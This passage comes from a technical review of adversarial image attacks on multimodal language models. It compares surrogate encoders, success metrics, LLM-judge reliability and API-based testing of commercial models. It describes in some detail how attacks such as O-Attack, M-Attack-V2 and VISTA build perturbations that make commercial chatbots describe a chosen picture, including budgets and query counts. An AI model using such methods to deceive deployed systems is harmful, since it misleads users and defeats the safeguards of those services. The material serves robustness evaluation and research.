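The type of budget may also make transfer asymmetric. The cosine in the formula is the same in both directions, but it applies when the budget limits the overall length of the change. RAO's budget limits each colour value separately, so the attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. For example, suppose an image has two colour values, and the gradient is $(1, 1)$ on model A and $(10, -1)$ on model B. An attack on A raises both values by $\epsilon$, which increases B's loss by $9\epsilon$ out of a possible $11\epsilon$. An attack on B raises the first value and lowers the second, which leaves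 A's loss unchanged.

Part of the difference may also come from the test procedure. The tester has to enlarge images altered on CLIP before trying them on ALBEF, and shrink images altered on ALBEF before trying them on CLIP. One kind of resizing may damage the alterations more than the other.

### Comparing how two models arrange images

Comparing the representations of two models number by number makes little sense. One model may use 768 numbers per image and another 1,024, and there is no reason for the tenth number to mean the same thing in both. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between images instead. A researcher runs the same $n$ images through both models, stores the resulting vectors as the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtracts the average from each column. Then

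$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent recipe may be easier to picture. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every image's vector and every other's, then take the cosine similarity of the two tables. The score is 1 if the tables match apart from their scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's vectors does not affect it.

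Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used CKA to compare the last five layers of surrogate and target models on 1,000 image-caption pairs from MSCOCO. The surrogates were two versions of CLIP, B/16 and the much larger G/14, and the targets were the MLLMs LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. For CLIP-G/14 and InternVL-3.5, some pairs of slightly earlier layers scored higher than the final pair. Within the surrogates, images and captions also matched across several late layers, and some earlier pairs matched at least as well as the final one.

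Most earlier attacks on MLLMs use only the surrogate's final layer. Nie and colleagues suspect that this ties the attack too closely to the surrogate, and their method, O-Attack, targets several late layers at once. It outperformed earlier methods on commercial models, which gives the idea some support. But O-Attack also randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the search and penalises changes that work much better on some surrogates than on others, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of layers helped.

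Two models can also have a high CKA score and still differ in ways that matter to an attacker, because large variations dominate the score. Suppose each model describes an image with two uncorrelated quantities. The first has a spread of 10 and is identical in both models. The second has a spread of 3 and is unrelated across them. The score is then $10^4/(10^4+3^4)$, or 0.99, yet an attack on the second quantity would have no reason to transfer. Nie and colleagues used ordinary images, as is usual with CKA, but an attack can push an image in directions where ordinary images hardly vary.

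### Patch sizes and encoder families

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a targeted attack called M-Attack-V2, provides the most detailed evidence on the choice of surrogate. It compares ten encoders: six versions of CLIP, three of DINOv2 (which learns from images without captions) and the one in BLIP-2. The CLIP models cut images into patches 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. Using 1,000 images, the paper measures how well an attack made on each encoder carries over to the representations of the other nine.

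In one study, researchers concluded that attacks are hardest to transfer between models with different patch sizes. They attributed this to vision transformers' gradients depending heavily on where the patch boundaries fall. When they computed gradients on the same model for two crops of the same picture, the cosine similarity between the gradients fell below 0.1 once the crops overlapped by less than 80%. Gradients from two models with different patch grids are unlikely to agree more closely.

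The scores only partly support this conclusion. Attacks from encoders with smaller patches scored between 0.21 and 0.39 on the two patch-32 CLIP models, while attacks from each of those two models scored 0.49 and 0.58 on the other. The patch-16 models showed no similar drop. Attacks from the patch-32 models scored between 0.53 and 0.61 on them, about the same as attacks from other patch-16 models.

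Attacks also transferred better in one direction than the other here, even within a family. For two CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, attacks scored 0.61 from the patch-32 model to the patch-16 model but 0.34 in reverse. Among the three sizes of DINOv2, attacks always transferred better from the smaller model to the larger. The widest gap was between 0.38 from small to large and 0.12 in reverse. This fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that simpler models make better surrogates, although they varied the complexity of much smaller classifiers.

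Zhao, Li and colleagues then used different sets of surrogate models to make attacks and tested them on three commercial models, all since superseded. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which, according to an LLM judge, the commercial model described the picture the attacker had chosen.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 models | 91 | 5 | 81 |
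| Two CLIP models, patch 14 | 94 | 6 | 92 |
| Two CLIP models, patch 16 | 96 | 16 | 91 |
| Two CLIP models, patch 32 | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| Four CLIP models, all three patch sizes | 99 | 67 | 97 |

Attacks made on DINOv2 succeeded against GPT-4o almost as often as those made on CLIP, even though DINOv2 has neither CLIP's parameters nor its training on captions. This is hard to explain by inheritance from CLIP. It is more likely that different kinds of training can produce the same features, though OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's encoder.

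Attacks on Claude 3.7 seem more likely to have worked because the model happened to resemble particular surrogates. Those made with the patch-32 pair succeeded in 70% of cases, while no other pair succeeded in more than 16%. Perhaps Claude 3.7 processed images in a way that suited changes made on a coarse grid, but nobody outside Anthropic can check. A tester who had used only patch-14 surrogates would have wrongly concluded that Claude 3.7 was very robust.

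Using varied surrogates also helps against newer targets. Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small MLLM, to the four CLIP models raised M-Attack-V2's success rate on three GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points. A change that has to work on several dissimilar surrogates can rely less on the quirks of any one of them.

A small experiment by Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, suggests that the encoder family affects how well an attack transfers. They tested an attack designed for CLIP encoders on four encoders. It succeeded in 82% of cases on CLIP, 52% on EVA-CLIP (a relative of CLIP), 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. This order is what we would expect if related encoders inherit the same weaknesses, though the attack still worked fairly often outside the CLIP family. But 82% is also the paper's white-box result, so the drop probably includes the usual loss when an attack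 is used on a model other than the one it was made on. The encoders also differ greatly in size, and Qian and Kang call the test preliminary.

### Does similarity cause transfer?

Models with similar representations, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), often also have similar training data, patch sizes and image resolutions. Any of these could be why an attack transfers between them, rather than the similar representations themselves.

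Some researchers try to separate the part of a gradient that models share from the part specific to one surrogate. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that the surrogate-specific part lies mostly in very fine patterns, which alternate rapidly from pixel to pixel. Their method splits the gradient into patterns of different fineness and multiplies each by $(1-d)^p$, where $d$ runs from 0 for a uniform shift to 1 for the finest pattern, and $p$ sets the filter's strength. With only CLIP models as surrogates, the method beat its rivals on five of six open models, whose encoders included SigLIP and AIMv2 as well as CLIP-style ones. The method also changes which image features the attack tries to match, so this result does not settle whether the filter isolates what models share.

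Researchers could run a better-controlled experiment by fixing one open target and training surrogates with the same architecture, data, patch size and accuracy. One group would get extra training to arrange ordinary images as the target does, which raises CKA, and a second would be trained to match the target's gradients. A control group would get the same amount of extra training with neither goal. The researchers would then run the same attack on every surrogate, altering only pixels so that changes in the caption's meaning could not affect the results.

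Attacks from the group with matched gradients should transfer better almost by definition, at least for small changes, so comparing the high-CKA group with the control group is more informative. If the high-CKA surrogates do no better than the controls, similar representations accompany transfer without causing it. If they do better only to the extent that their gradients also match the target's, similarity matters because of its effect on the gradients. Swapping surrogate and target would then measure how much transfer depends on the target's own vulnerability.

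To test whether a model inherits its vulnerability from a copied encoder, researchers could take an open MLLM with a frozen CLIP encoder and build a twin whose encoder has the same architecture and training data but started from different random parameters. If attacks made on the original CLIP succeed much more often on the first model than on the twin, the copied parameters are responsible for the difference. Attacks that still work on the twin must transfer because of the architecture, the data or the training method. A second twin trained on different data would help separate these causes.

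## What counts as a successful attack

An attack's success rate depends on the rule for counting successes. Researchers use several rules, and changing the rule can reduce the measured success rate of the same attack on the same model from 23% to less than 1%.

### Errors in retrieval

Some retrieval errors at rank 1 would have happened without the attack, so it matters how the success rate treats them. Let $C$ be the set of queries that the model gets right on clean inputs and $A$ the set that it gets right under attack. One definition of the attack success rate (ASR) is

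$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{|C \setminus A|}{|C|}$$

where $C \setminus A$ contains the queries that were right before the attack and wrong after it. The code released with Set-level Guidance Attack follows this rule and leaves out queries that the model already got wrong. The alternative is to count every error under attack and divide by the number of all queries. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, define the rate for image classifiers in this second way.

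Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 queries right. Under attack, 640 of the 850 stay right, and 10 of the other 150 become right by luck. The first definition gives a success rate of 210 out of 850, or 24.7%. The second gives 350 errors out of 1,000, or 35.0%, although the model made 150 errors before the attack. Accuracy drops by 20 percentage points, from 85% to 65%.

The two search directions also differ in how hard they are to attack. An image in Flickr30K has five correct captions, and the attack fails if any of them ranks first, while a caption has only one correct image. This may be one reason RAO's transfer from ALBEF to CLIP succeeded more often on caption queries than on image queries.

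### Lower scores for captions and answers

For captioning, researchers usually report how far an average score falls. RAO's altered images, for example, lowered BLIP's CIDEr score by 21%. CIDEr scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with human captions, giving more weight to rare sequences. An average doesn't show whether all the captions became slightly worse or a fifth of them became useless while the rest stayed the same.

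For question answering, the usual measure is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, the difference is 15 points, but at least a quarter of the answers that had been right are now wrong. The share is higher if the attack also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

Accuracy also depends on how the tester matches answers. If the reference answer is "dog", a strict comparison rejects "The animal is a dog". *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) avoids this by prompting models to answer in the style of the reference answers, without articles and with exactly "yes" or "no" where that applies. An attack that only makes a model ignore these instructions could still lower its measured accuracy. Yes/no questions can instead make an attack look weaker than it is, because a model that can no longer see anything useful will still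 guess about half of the answers correctly if the right answers are evenly split.

### A changed answer and a chosen answer

An attack may change a model's answer without adding the content the attacker chose. Liu and Lao (2026) measured both effects on the same answers in *VisInject*. They altered photographs by up to 16/255 to make open models mention a chosen phrase, then compared 6,615 answers with those for the clean photographs.

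An automatic comparison of the wording found a change in 66.4% of cases. An LLM judge rated the change substantial or complete in 46.6%. Only 50 answers, or 0.756%, contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained the phrase or something very close to it.

The 66.4% includes BLIP-2, whose answers did not change in any of its 2,205 cases, so more than 99% of the other models' answers must have changed. A measure that flags nearly every answer probably counts much harmless rewording. Reported alone, the 66.4% would make the attack look very strong, but it does show that the attack often disrupted the answers, which the 0.756% does not.

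### Comparing captions with an LLM judge

Most recent targeted attacks on MLLMs try to make one picture look like another to the model. To score them, researchers use GPTScore, which works in three steps:

1. The target model describes the attacked image.
2. The same model, given the same prompt, describes the target picture, which is the one that the attacker wants it to see.
3. An LLM judge reads the two descriptions and rates their similarity from 0 to 1.

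If $s_i$ is the score of the $i$-th of $n$ image pairs and $\tau$ the threshold for success, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Researchers also report the average of the scores, which needs no threshold.

The usual threshold for success is a score of 0.5. The judge's instructions assign scores from 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details", and scores from 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share only a general theme, so a score of exactly 0.5 fits both bands. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) counts a score of exactly 0.5 as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing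 and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires a score above 0.5.

The instructions are also lenient in telling the judge to ignore fine details and to give a high score when one description contains extra information that does not contradict the other. If the target picture shows a bus and the attacked photograph shows a cat, a description that mentions both might pass. GPTScore measures whether the target content appeared, even if the original content remains.

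### One attack at five thresholds

Wang and colleagues report results at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, which shows how much the choice of threshold affects the success rate. They compared their own method, PRAF-Attack, with several others on 1,000 image pairs. The others included M-Attack, which matches random crops of the attacked image to the target picture and is the predecessor of M-Attack-V2. The table gives success rates in percent.

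| Threshold | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack on MiniCPM-o 4.5 | PRAF-Attack on LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 60.8 | 90.2 | 88.6 |
| 0.6 | 9.8 | 40.8 | 77.4 | 74.3 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 31.8 | 66.3 | 71.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 17.7 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 13.2 | 39.5 |

M-Attack succeeded on 230 of the 1,000 pairs at the lowest threshold, 0.5, but on only 21 at 0.8 and two at 0.9. More than half of the 230 scored below 0.6, so most of its successes passed narrowly. Most of the failures scored far below the threshold. M-Attack's average score on GPT-5.4 was 0.255, and the numbers in the table imply that the 770 failed pairs averaged about 0.13 to 0.16. The judge's instructions assign scores that low to unrelated descriptions.

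The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks. Wang and colleagues write that the advantage of their method, PRAF-Attack, becomes more pronounced at strict thresholds. This is true of the ratio between success rates, since PRAF-Attack succeeded 2.6 times as often as M-Attack at a threshold of 0.5 and 15 times as often at 0.9. But the difference between the success rates shrank from 37.8 percentage points to 2.8, and the ratio of 15 comes from 30 successes for PRAF-Attack and two for M-Attack.

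Changing the threshold can reverse comparisons between models. MiniCPM-o looks slightly more vulnerable than LLaVA at 0.5, but at 0.9 the attack succeeds three times as often on LLaVA. This may be because LLaVA writes plainer captions, so two of its captions are more likely to be nearly identical. If so, the success rate at 0.9 partly measures captioning style.

The right threshold depends on the purpose of the test. A threshold of 0.5 is defensible for testing whether a model can mistake one main subject for another, but 0.8 is more suitable if the concern is a detailed false description. Publishing all the scores would let readers choose their own threshold.

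The setup can also change results at the same threshold. For M-Attack on GPT-5.4, Jia and colleagues report 21.9% at 0.5, close to the 23.0% in the table, but they used five surrogates instead of three and allowed captions of 25 words instead of 20. The agreement may be partly luck. When Wang and colleagues gave M-Attack five surrogates, its success rate on the open model InternVL3-78B rose from 43.1% to 66.1%, but Jia and colleagues measured 44.0% on that model with what appear to be the same five. The other known differences include the caption prompt and the random choice of target pictures, and it is unclear how these could produce a 22-point gap.

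### The form of the question

A tester can ask an open question, such as what the picture shows, or a closed one that restricts the possible answers. Liang and colleagues compared the two using PIA-Mix, an untargeted attack they designed to transfer from image classifiers. During the search, PIA-Mix warps the image as if the camera had moved and makes other changes to its size and position.

On Qwen2-VL, the attack succeeded in 89% of cases with closed questions and 79% with open ones. On GPT-4o, it succeeded in 50% of cases with closed questions and 67% with open ones. A tester would therefore find a gap of 39 points between the models using only closed questions, but 12 points using only open ones.

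Because the effect runs in opposite directions, no fixed correction can convert one kind of result into the other. The effect may also come from scoring and guessing rather than from the attack. An open question about a photograph of a terrier may get the answer "a small dog", which a strict scorer could mark as wrong even for the clean image. A closed question that lists the options would avoid this error but let the model guess. To separate these effects from the attack, a tester needs the error rate on clean images for each form of question.

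### The number of image pairs

Jia and colleagues tested their attack, IAU-FOA, on six commercial models. Its success rate averaged 75.0% with 1,000 image pairs and 85.5% in their smaller experiments with 100 pairs.

A confidence interval shows how much of such a gap chance could explain. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

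On GPT-5.4, IAU-FOA succeeded on 81% of the 100 pairs, with an interval from 73.3% to 88.7%. It succeeded on 67.2% of the 1,000 pairs, with an interval from 64.3% to 70.1%, which does not overlap the first.

The other five models also had higher rates on the smaller set, by 6 to 15 points. This is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all six models saw the same 100 pairs, and an easy set would raise every rate at once. But even if the attack on each pair succeeded on either all six models or none, the standard error of a 75% average would be only 4.3 points with 100 random pairs. A gap of at least 10.5 points in either direction would then occur in roughly 2% of random draws. Jia and colleagues do not say how they chose the 100 pairs, so the draw may not have been random.

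Tuning is another possible cause. The researchers chose several of the attack's settings using runs of 100 pairs on these same six models. For instance, they tried six values for the number of clusters into which the attack groups local image features and kept the one with the highest average, 85.5%. Picking the best of several noisy results favours settings that happen to suit those particular pairs. But the four next-best values gave between 82% and 84%, still far above 75.0%.

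Jia and colleagues also ran two rival attacks on both sets of pairs, using the method-specific settings from the attacks' original papers. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on the six commercial models.

| Attack | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| IAU-FOA | 85.5 | 75.0 |
| MPCAttack | 69.0 | 58.9 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 63.8 | 53.7 |

All three attacks scored about 10 points higher on the smaller set. If tuning were the main cause, IAU-FOA should have gained much more than its rivals. Easier pairs would explain the pattern better. The commercial models may also have changed between the runs, and tuning may still have contributed a little. Wang and colleagues saw a similar gap with PRAF-Attack, which averaged 75.0% across five models on 1,000 pairs and 81.4% on 100 pairs that they describe as randomly sampled.

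A tester can guard against both problems by choosing settings on one set of pairs and reporting results on another. A confidence interval of 3 percentage points either way requires about 1,070 random pairs when the success rate is near 50%. Strict thresholds also need large samples because successes become rare. If an attack never succeeds in 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

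### How reliable are LLM judges?

The reliability of GPTScore depends on its judge. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues report checking its scores against human ratings. Liu and Lao did check their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the "human labeller" in their paper was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. On 110 cases, the two models' verdicts about the chosen content had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that the two models applied the instructions similarly, but not that people would agree with them.

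The largest human audit of such judges in an adversarial setting concerns text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. People labelled 6,642 answers that four open models had given under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did little better than guessing. Under the same attack, one judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers and 58% on another's, so such errors can distort comparisons between models as well as attack success rates.

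The audit tested the judges on an unusually difficult selection of answers. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, they considered 1,437 of these 6,642 answers harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. The result therefore does not mean that half of all verdicts are wrong.

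It is uncertain how far this carries over to caption comparison, which seems easier. The judge only has to decide whether two short descriptions have the same subject, not what someone intended or whether a piece of advice is dangerous. There is also some indirect evidence that GPTScore rarely mistakes unrelated captions for matches. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an older attack called COA had an average score below 0.03 on all twelve models and never succeeded on more than 0.3% of pairs. If the judge often matched unrelated captions, COA should have scored higher.

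Partial matches are a greater worry. An attacked image can produce a caption that blends two scenes, and nobody has shown that the judge scores such captions as a person would. The audit found judges unreliable on this sort of unusual output. More than half of M-Attack's successes on GPT-5.4 scored between 0.5 and 0.6, where a small error by the judge can change the verdict. Using several judges may not help, because the audit also found cases where they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

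*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. This removes false successes but does not add the successes that the judge missed. If $a$ is the reported rate, $q$ the precision and $m$ the share of reported failures that people would call successes, the corrected rate is

$$a\,q + (1-a)\,m$$

The judge marked 23.0% of M-Attack's attempts on GPT-5.4 as successes. If people confirmed 80% of those successes and found that 5% of the failures were really successes, removing the false successes would lower the rate to 18.4%, and adding the missed ones would raise it to 22.3%. A human audit therefore has to include some of the pairs that the judge marked as failures.

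### Controls

The first control is a clean-image test, in which the tester runs the whole procedure without the attack and scores the model's description of each unaltered photograph against its description of the target picture. Two randomly chosen photographs may both show a man on a bicycle, and the pair would then count as a success at 0.5 without any attack. Jia and colleagues found that the original and target pictures were slightly more alike before the attack in successful cases than in failed ones, with average CLIP similarities of 0.475 and 0.466 on the commercial models. The difference is small, but testers need a clean-image result to know how many successes the attack did not cause. Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported one, but Wang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues did not.

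The next control is random noise of the same size as the attack. At a budget of 16/255, the tester can raise or lower every colour value by 16 at random, then caption and score the image as usual. Noise this strong may make descriptions vaguer or change their wording, which an untargeted test could count as a success. The gap between the score under attack and the score with noise shows how much the deliberate choice of changes contributed. For captioning and question answering, the tester should report the clean score, the score with noise and the score under attack side by side.

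For targeted attacks, it also helps to have the model describe the target picture twice and to score the two descriptions against each other. Even two descriptions of the same picture may not always reach 0.9 if the model varies its wording. M-Attack's 0.2% success rate at that threshold would be stronger evidence of a weak attack if 95% of repeated descriptions passed than if only 30% did.

The judge's scores need to be checked against human ratings. Raters should see the two descriptions without knowing which attack or model produced them, and at least two people should rate each pair so that the tester can measure how much raters disagree. The sample should cover the full range of scores, with extra pairs near the threshold, and the tester should weight the results to match the full set. Raters can check the judge's scores from the descriptions alone, but they also need to see some of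 the images to confirm that the attacked image still looks like the original.

GPTScore's judge never sees the attacked image, which gives it a protection that some other methods lack. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that small changes to an image can also mislead judges that look at it directly.

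## Testing commercial models through an API

A developer that tests its own model has the weights. It can compute gradients on the exact image encoder, run white-box attacks, and test the model with and without the finished product's surrounding software. Most other testers have only the API. For example, a company that builds an insurance app on another firm's model can send it photographs of damaged cars and read the answers. An academic with a paid account has the same access, and so does an outside auditor, though an auditor may negotiate more.

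Some commercial models have open weights. Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on ten models they call frontier commercial models, but they describe four of them (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware could run a white-box attack on those four, and it would probably succeed more often than an attack through the API.

### Embeddings, labels and answers

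An embedding API returns the vector for an image or a text, which customers use for search and classification. The tester can compute the cosine similarities from these vectors and so measure the image-text match directly. Suppose the aim is to give an altered picture $x'$ a chosen wrong label $t^*$. The tester can follow the margin

$$m(x') = \mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x'), f_T(t^*)\big) - \max_{t\neq t^*}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x'), f_T(t)\big)$$

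where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are now the target's own encoders. The attack succeeds once $m$ is above zero. If the margin rises from −0.15 to −0.02, the label is still right, but the tester can see that the attack has almost worked.

A chat API returns only text, so the tester has to infer the match from the answers. In the same near miss, the model might still describe a dog on a beach, and the tester could not tell whether the model was close to an error. If the answer is wrong, the tester also cannot tell whether the fault lies in the encoder, the language model or some other part of the service.

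Some image-labelling services return probabilities with their labels. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a test of one such service, Google Cloud Vision, on 50 images. The attack used the returned probabilities to guide its search, repeatedly changing each image to lower the highest probability among the image's original top three labels.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) reports a test of Titan, Amazon's embedding model. The researchers tried to make Titan match each image to a randomly chosen label, within a perturbation budget of 16/255. Images made on open CLIP models succeeded only 3% of the time. A query attack, which used the similarities that Titan returned, succeeded 30% of the time, and a hybrid that started the query attack from the transferred images succeeded 42% of the time. The paper gives a sample of 50 images for Titan, which cannot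 produce a rate of 3%, so the transfer figure presumably comes from a different sample. With 50 images per attack, chance could also explain the 12-point gap between the hybrid and the plain query attack.

The researchers suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that the hybrid attack also works on unrelated models. The 3% success rate is weak evidence of a link to CLIP, because in their tests on open models, transfer succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases between closely related encoders and in at most 1% between unrelated ones.

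The query attack cost $125.51 per 100 pictures at Amazon's price of $0.00006 per image, which works out to about 21,000 queries per picture. The hybrid attack needed about 18,000. Making 21,000 queries would cost about $52 per picture at the $0.0025 per query that the paper quotes for a Google embedding model.

Even a direct measurement of similarity is not enough to determine how much harm an attack does. On ImageBind, an open embedding model, a query attack that raised the average similarity to 0.26 changed the label in 98% of cases. But the same pictures almost never made an image generator that uses those embeddings draw the chosen content. When the researchers continued the attack until the similarity reached 0.37, the generator drew that content in 38% of cases.

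In *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong and colleagues (2023) used open surrogate models to alter pictures, then counted how often commercial chatbots described them wrongly. The attack succeeded in 22% of cases on Google's Bard, 26% on Microsoft's Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The South China Morning Post, in *Chinese scientists’ attack on ChatGPT shows how criminals can use weak spots*, reports that they used 200 altered pictures. With that many, the 95% interval for Bard is about 16% to 28%, so the results don't show a clear difference between Bard and Bing Chat, but ERNIE Bot was clearly easier to fool. According to *Attack Bard* (2023), the project's code repository, Bard made no errors on the unaltered pictures.

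### What an API hides or changes

The image that reaches the model may differ from the file the tester sends. A service may shrink a large image, enlarge a small one, cut it into tiles or compress it, and each step can weaken the adversarial perturbation. Saving the image as a JPEG before sending it can also change it. A lossless format such as PNG avoids compression losses, but saving still rounds every colour value to a whole number, so the tester should compute the final perturbation from the saved file.

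Ordinary compression probably does little to block the strongest attacks. When Jia and colleagues compressed their altered pictures as JPEGs at quality 75, the average success rate of their attack, IAU-FOA, on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 80.3%. The effect of resolution is harder to judge, because their pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a phone photograph. When a service shrinks a large photograph, it blends neighbouring pixels, which could remove some alterations and leave others. A company should therefore also test pictures at the size its customers send.

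Dong and colleagues found that Bard's filters screened pictures for faces and toxic content. They rejected 1% of the unaltered pictures and 5% of those altered by the more successful attack. Testers need to count such refusals separately. Counting them as failed attacks would make the model itself look more robust than it is, while counting them as wrong descriptions would inflate the attack's success rate.

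Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same picture can produce different answers. Suppose that a picture misleads the model with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. The probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability $p=0.3$ of answering wrongly each time it is shown a picture, the chance of at least one wrong answer in five independent attempts is 83%. A tester who counts an attack as successful if any of the five answers is wrong will therefore report a much higher success rate than one who averages the five. Averaging suits an app that asks once per picture, while counting any wrong answer suits a situation in which someone can keep trying. Setting the temperature to zero, where the API allows it, reduces the variation between answers but may not remove it.

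Providers can also change a model, its image processing or its filters without changing the name customers use. Nie and colleagues sent their API queries through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, which adds another step testers do not control. They warn against treating a result from one version or endpoint as a measurement of another in the same family.

### O-Attack on current commercial models

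Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 randomly chosen target pictures and used three CLIP models to alter the photographs. They used the ten commercial models' answers only to score the finished attack. At 16/255, O-Attack's average success rate across the ten models was 77.1%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. The rate ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok.

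They ran additional tests on six of the ten. The table gives all results in percent. The first two columns are success rates, and the last two are accuracies on questions about the original photographs.

| Model | Success at 16/255 | Success at 8/255 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2 | 52.0 | 69.6 | 21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.6 | 40.0 | 45.2 | 7.4 |
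| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.9 | 53.0 | 67.6 | 22.3 |
| Grok | 85.7 | 57.0 | 45.2 | 14.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83.2 | 59.0 | 78.8 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7 | 25.0 | 57.5 | 10.3 |
| Average | 81.4 | 47.7 | 60.7 | 16.1 |

The models differ more at the smaller budget. At 16/255 the attack's success rates on all six were within nine percentage points of each other, but at 8/255 it succeeded more than twice as often on Qwen 3.5 as on Kimi K2.5. Every rate at 8/255 is a whole-number percentage, which suggests about 100 pictures per model. With a sample that small, differences of a few points are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain why Kimi's 25% is so far below the others.

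Nie and colleagues tested question answering with 300 photographs and some of their questions from VQA v2.0, a standard dataset. They altered the photographs to resemble 300 others, without using the questions. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, on a measure that gives partial credit for answers that only a few human annotators gave. The altered photographs therefore impair question answering as well as the general descriptions on which most of these studies rely.

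The accuracies are less useful for ranking the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok scored only 45.2% on clean photographs, perhaps because they phrased correct answers differently from the annotators. Qwen 3.5 had the largest drop, 58.3 percentage points, but Claude lost the largest share of its clean accuracy, about 84%.

Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently protect them from the deception. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high effort. These are again whole numbers, and if they come from 100 pictures, the increase may be due to chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if six pictures went from failure to success and none went the other way, but a likely one if 16 went from failure to success and ten went the other way. The result is better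 evidence that reasoning gives no large protection than that it makes the models more vulnerable.

A plausible reason is that reasoning works on what the encoder has passed on. If that information describes a marina, more reasoning will mostly produce a better description of a marina. Some models did describe something odd, however. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 called one altered picture distorted and glitched, though it still reported canal boats, which was the attack's goal. Nie and colleagues also found that altered pictures can make commercial models much less reliable at image moderation.

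### VISTA: using answers to decide where to change the picture

A chat API gives no gradients or similarities, but its answers can still reveal which parts of a picture matter. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used this in VISTA, an attack published in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. Cover one region of the photograph with a grey square and ask a model to describe what remains. Two more prompts test how readily the model reports the target content. Repeat this for 40 regions.
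2. Compare the answers with a description of the uncovered photograph, and give a high score to regions where covering them changed the answers most or made the model more likely to report the target content.
3. Alter the photograph on eight open encoders, with larger changes allowed in the high-scoring regions.

VISTA sends 121 queries per photograph, one for the first description and three for each of 40 regions. This is far fewer than the 21,000 in the Titan test because VISTA uses the answers only to choose where to make changes, and computes the changes on the open encoders. One version sends the queries to the target model. The other sends them to the open model Qwen3-VL and never queries the target while building the attack, so it is a pure transfer attack.

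On 100 image pairs with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the version of the attack that queried the target model succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The transfer-only version reached 93%, 81% and 64%. These gaps of 4 to 6 points could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether querying the target helps.

The rates look high partly because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted any similarity score of at least 0.3 as a success. At the more common threshold of 0.5, the first version's rates fall to 69%, 59% and 31%. However, they did check the judge by having three people rate 300 answers without seeing its verdicts, and the majority rating agreed with the judge in 93.7% of cases. Switching among four ways of asking for a description changed the success rate by at most 3 points.

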